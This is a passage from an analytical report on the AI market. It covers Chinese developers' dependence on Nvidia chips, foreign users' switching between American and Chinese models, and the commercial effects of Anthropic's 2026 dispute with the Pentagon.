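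Software is a further obstacle, and it affects training models more than running them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips and run into persistent technical problems. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. Training may keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and one fault can stop them all. If a chip fails while processing a customer's question, the question can be sent to another chip. A Chinese developer can therefore replace Nvidia's chips for running models long before it can replace them for training.

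In November The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in other countries. The new US rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies threatens that access.

If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. Its customers would be using technology about three months older, even if each new model were as advanced for its date as before. That would hurt Moonshot in a market that changes monthly, but it would not put the company out of business.

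Moonshot's forecast is also for a complete loss of access, which may not happen, because the new rule will be hard to enforce. The company may have its own reasons for predicting a long delay. The prediction would strengthen a request to Chinese officials for permission to import American chips, though it would also alarm investors.

Nvidia has won few concessions from the Chinese government because the US government decides what Nvidia may ship. By the reasoning of the $400 million example, Nvidia should be in a strong position, since China would need years to replace it and it already has other customers, but China's slow progress in replacing it gives bargaining power mainly to the United States. The Chinese government has also accepted a shortage now to have its own supplier later, a kind of motive that a comparison of immediate losses misses.

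Huawei's actual shipments would show how quickly this is changing. It would be even more useful to know how many large Chinese models were trained entirely on Chinese chips, and how much longer the training took. For Moonshot, the test is to compare the dates of its next few releases with how many foreign chips it could still rent.

### Foreign users and American models

Foreign customers of American AI companies can choose Chinese models, and many did so in early 2025. RAND, a US research organisation, found that Chinese models' share of worldwide visits to AI model websites rose from 3 percent to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model that January. Website visits are a reasonable measure of chatbot use in a browser, but they miss companies that send requests through an API and anyone who runs a downloaded model. They also do little to distinguish people who try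 a model once from those who use it regularly. Part of the increase had reversed by August 2025, when RAND found that American services again had about 93 percent of visits.

Software developers moved further towards Chinese models than website visitors did. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, published a study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025. It found that over about a year, Chinese open-weight models processed 13 percent of the marketplace's text in an average week, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. In mid-February 2026, Chinese models overtook American ones in weekly volume on OpenRouter. RAND's peak was also 13 percent, but this is a coincidence because RAND counted website visits, not text. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a marketplace in order to compare models and prices, while a large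 bank usually buys directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft's cloud. The volume data show that developers who can switch easily will often choose a Chinese model, but they are weak evidence of what a large bank would do.

Better evidence comes from countries where American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 percent of the market in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, far above its share in most of the world. People there might have preferred ChatGPT, but they found a substitute. A government that cuts off foreign users elsewhere should expect them to find one too, at least for ordinary chatbot use.

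Lower quality still keeps some customers from replacing American models with Chinese ones. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A model seven months behind is probably good enough for a shop that wants product descriptions translated into Indonesian. A security team may lose much more by using one, because attackers could be using the newer model. If US rules slow down developers such as Moonshot, the gap may widen and make American models harder to replace.

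The time needed to switch varies even more than the quality. A student can open another website in a minute. Suppose an insurance company in Jakarta has built a claims system on Claude, with 300 sets of instructions that staff have tested on past claims. To move to Qwen, it must rerun the tests, correct the instructions that no longer work and perhaps get its regulator's approval. That could take four months. If Claude became unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did in June, the company would need people to process claims until the new system was ready. Keeping Qwen installed as a reserve would shorten the wait.

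The June shutdown was a natural experiment, but outsiders don't yet have the data to analyse it. Anthropic and the cloud companies know which foreign customers left when Fable 5 went offline, where they went and whether they came back on 1 July. Comparing those customers' weekly spending with that of similar customers who had never used Fable 5 would show more clearly how replaceable American models are than any count of website visits.

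### What the refusal did to Anthropic's business

Anthropic could easily afford the direct cost of its refusal. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of its revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year in mid-February 2026, two weeks before the break. The ban on other federal agencies using its products and the threat to its dealings with contractors were much more dangerous.

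Some customers left or hesitated. In sworn statements filed in March, Anthropic's executives said that one partner had switched to a rival's model, ending more than $100 million in expected business. They also said the designation had disrupted talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million, Reuters reported. These sworn claims were specific, but Anthropic was seeking an injunction and had to show that it was being harmed, so its executives said little about customers it had gained.

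Consumers, by contrast, moved toward Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that nearly four times as many Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones that day as the day before. Given the timing, the dispute was very likely a cause of this sudden shift, but the shift is weak evidence of how many new Claude users stayed or paid.

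Anthropic's total annualized revenue also rose steeply, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in mid-February and $30 billion in early April. It grew roughly 7 percent a week before mid-February and 11 percent a week afterwards. The refusal may not explain the faster growth, because the later period includes two weeks before it and the figures are rounded. Anthropic had also released a new model and advertised during the Super Bowl in early February, and its coding tools were already spreading quickly through large companies. The court suspended most of the government's measures on 26 March, so the growth doesn't show what the full ban would have done.

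We can say with some confidence that the refusal didn't stop Anthropic from growing. It probably lost some business customers and gained some consumers, at least for a while, but we don't know whether it gained or lost overall. It would help to compare Pentagon contractors with similar companies that do no military work. Suppose that 20 of 100 contractors stopped using Claude in the month after the designation, compared with 5 of 100 of the other companies. The designation would then be the likely reason for about 15 of the contractors' departures. Anthropic has the records to make this comparison but has not published one.

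There is less evidence about staff. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) describes a report in August that Amodei was worried new employees were not joining for the company's mission, though one might expect the refusal to have attracted people who share Anthropic's aims. If the report is right, Anthropic had no trouble hiring, but a company growing that fast would attract people even without the refusal. OpenAI lost at least one senior employee over its own agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned in March and said that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation.

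One resignation and one reported worry can't establish a trend. To identify one, we would need to know how many people accepted job offers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before and after February, how many resigned, and how many moved between these companies. The figures for AI safety researchers and engineers would matter most, because a frontier developer can replace a lost customer more easily than the people who build its next model.
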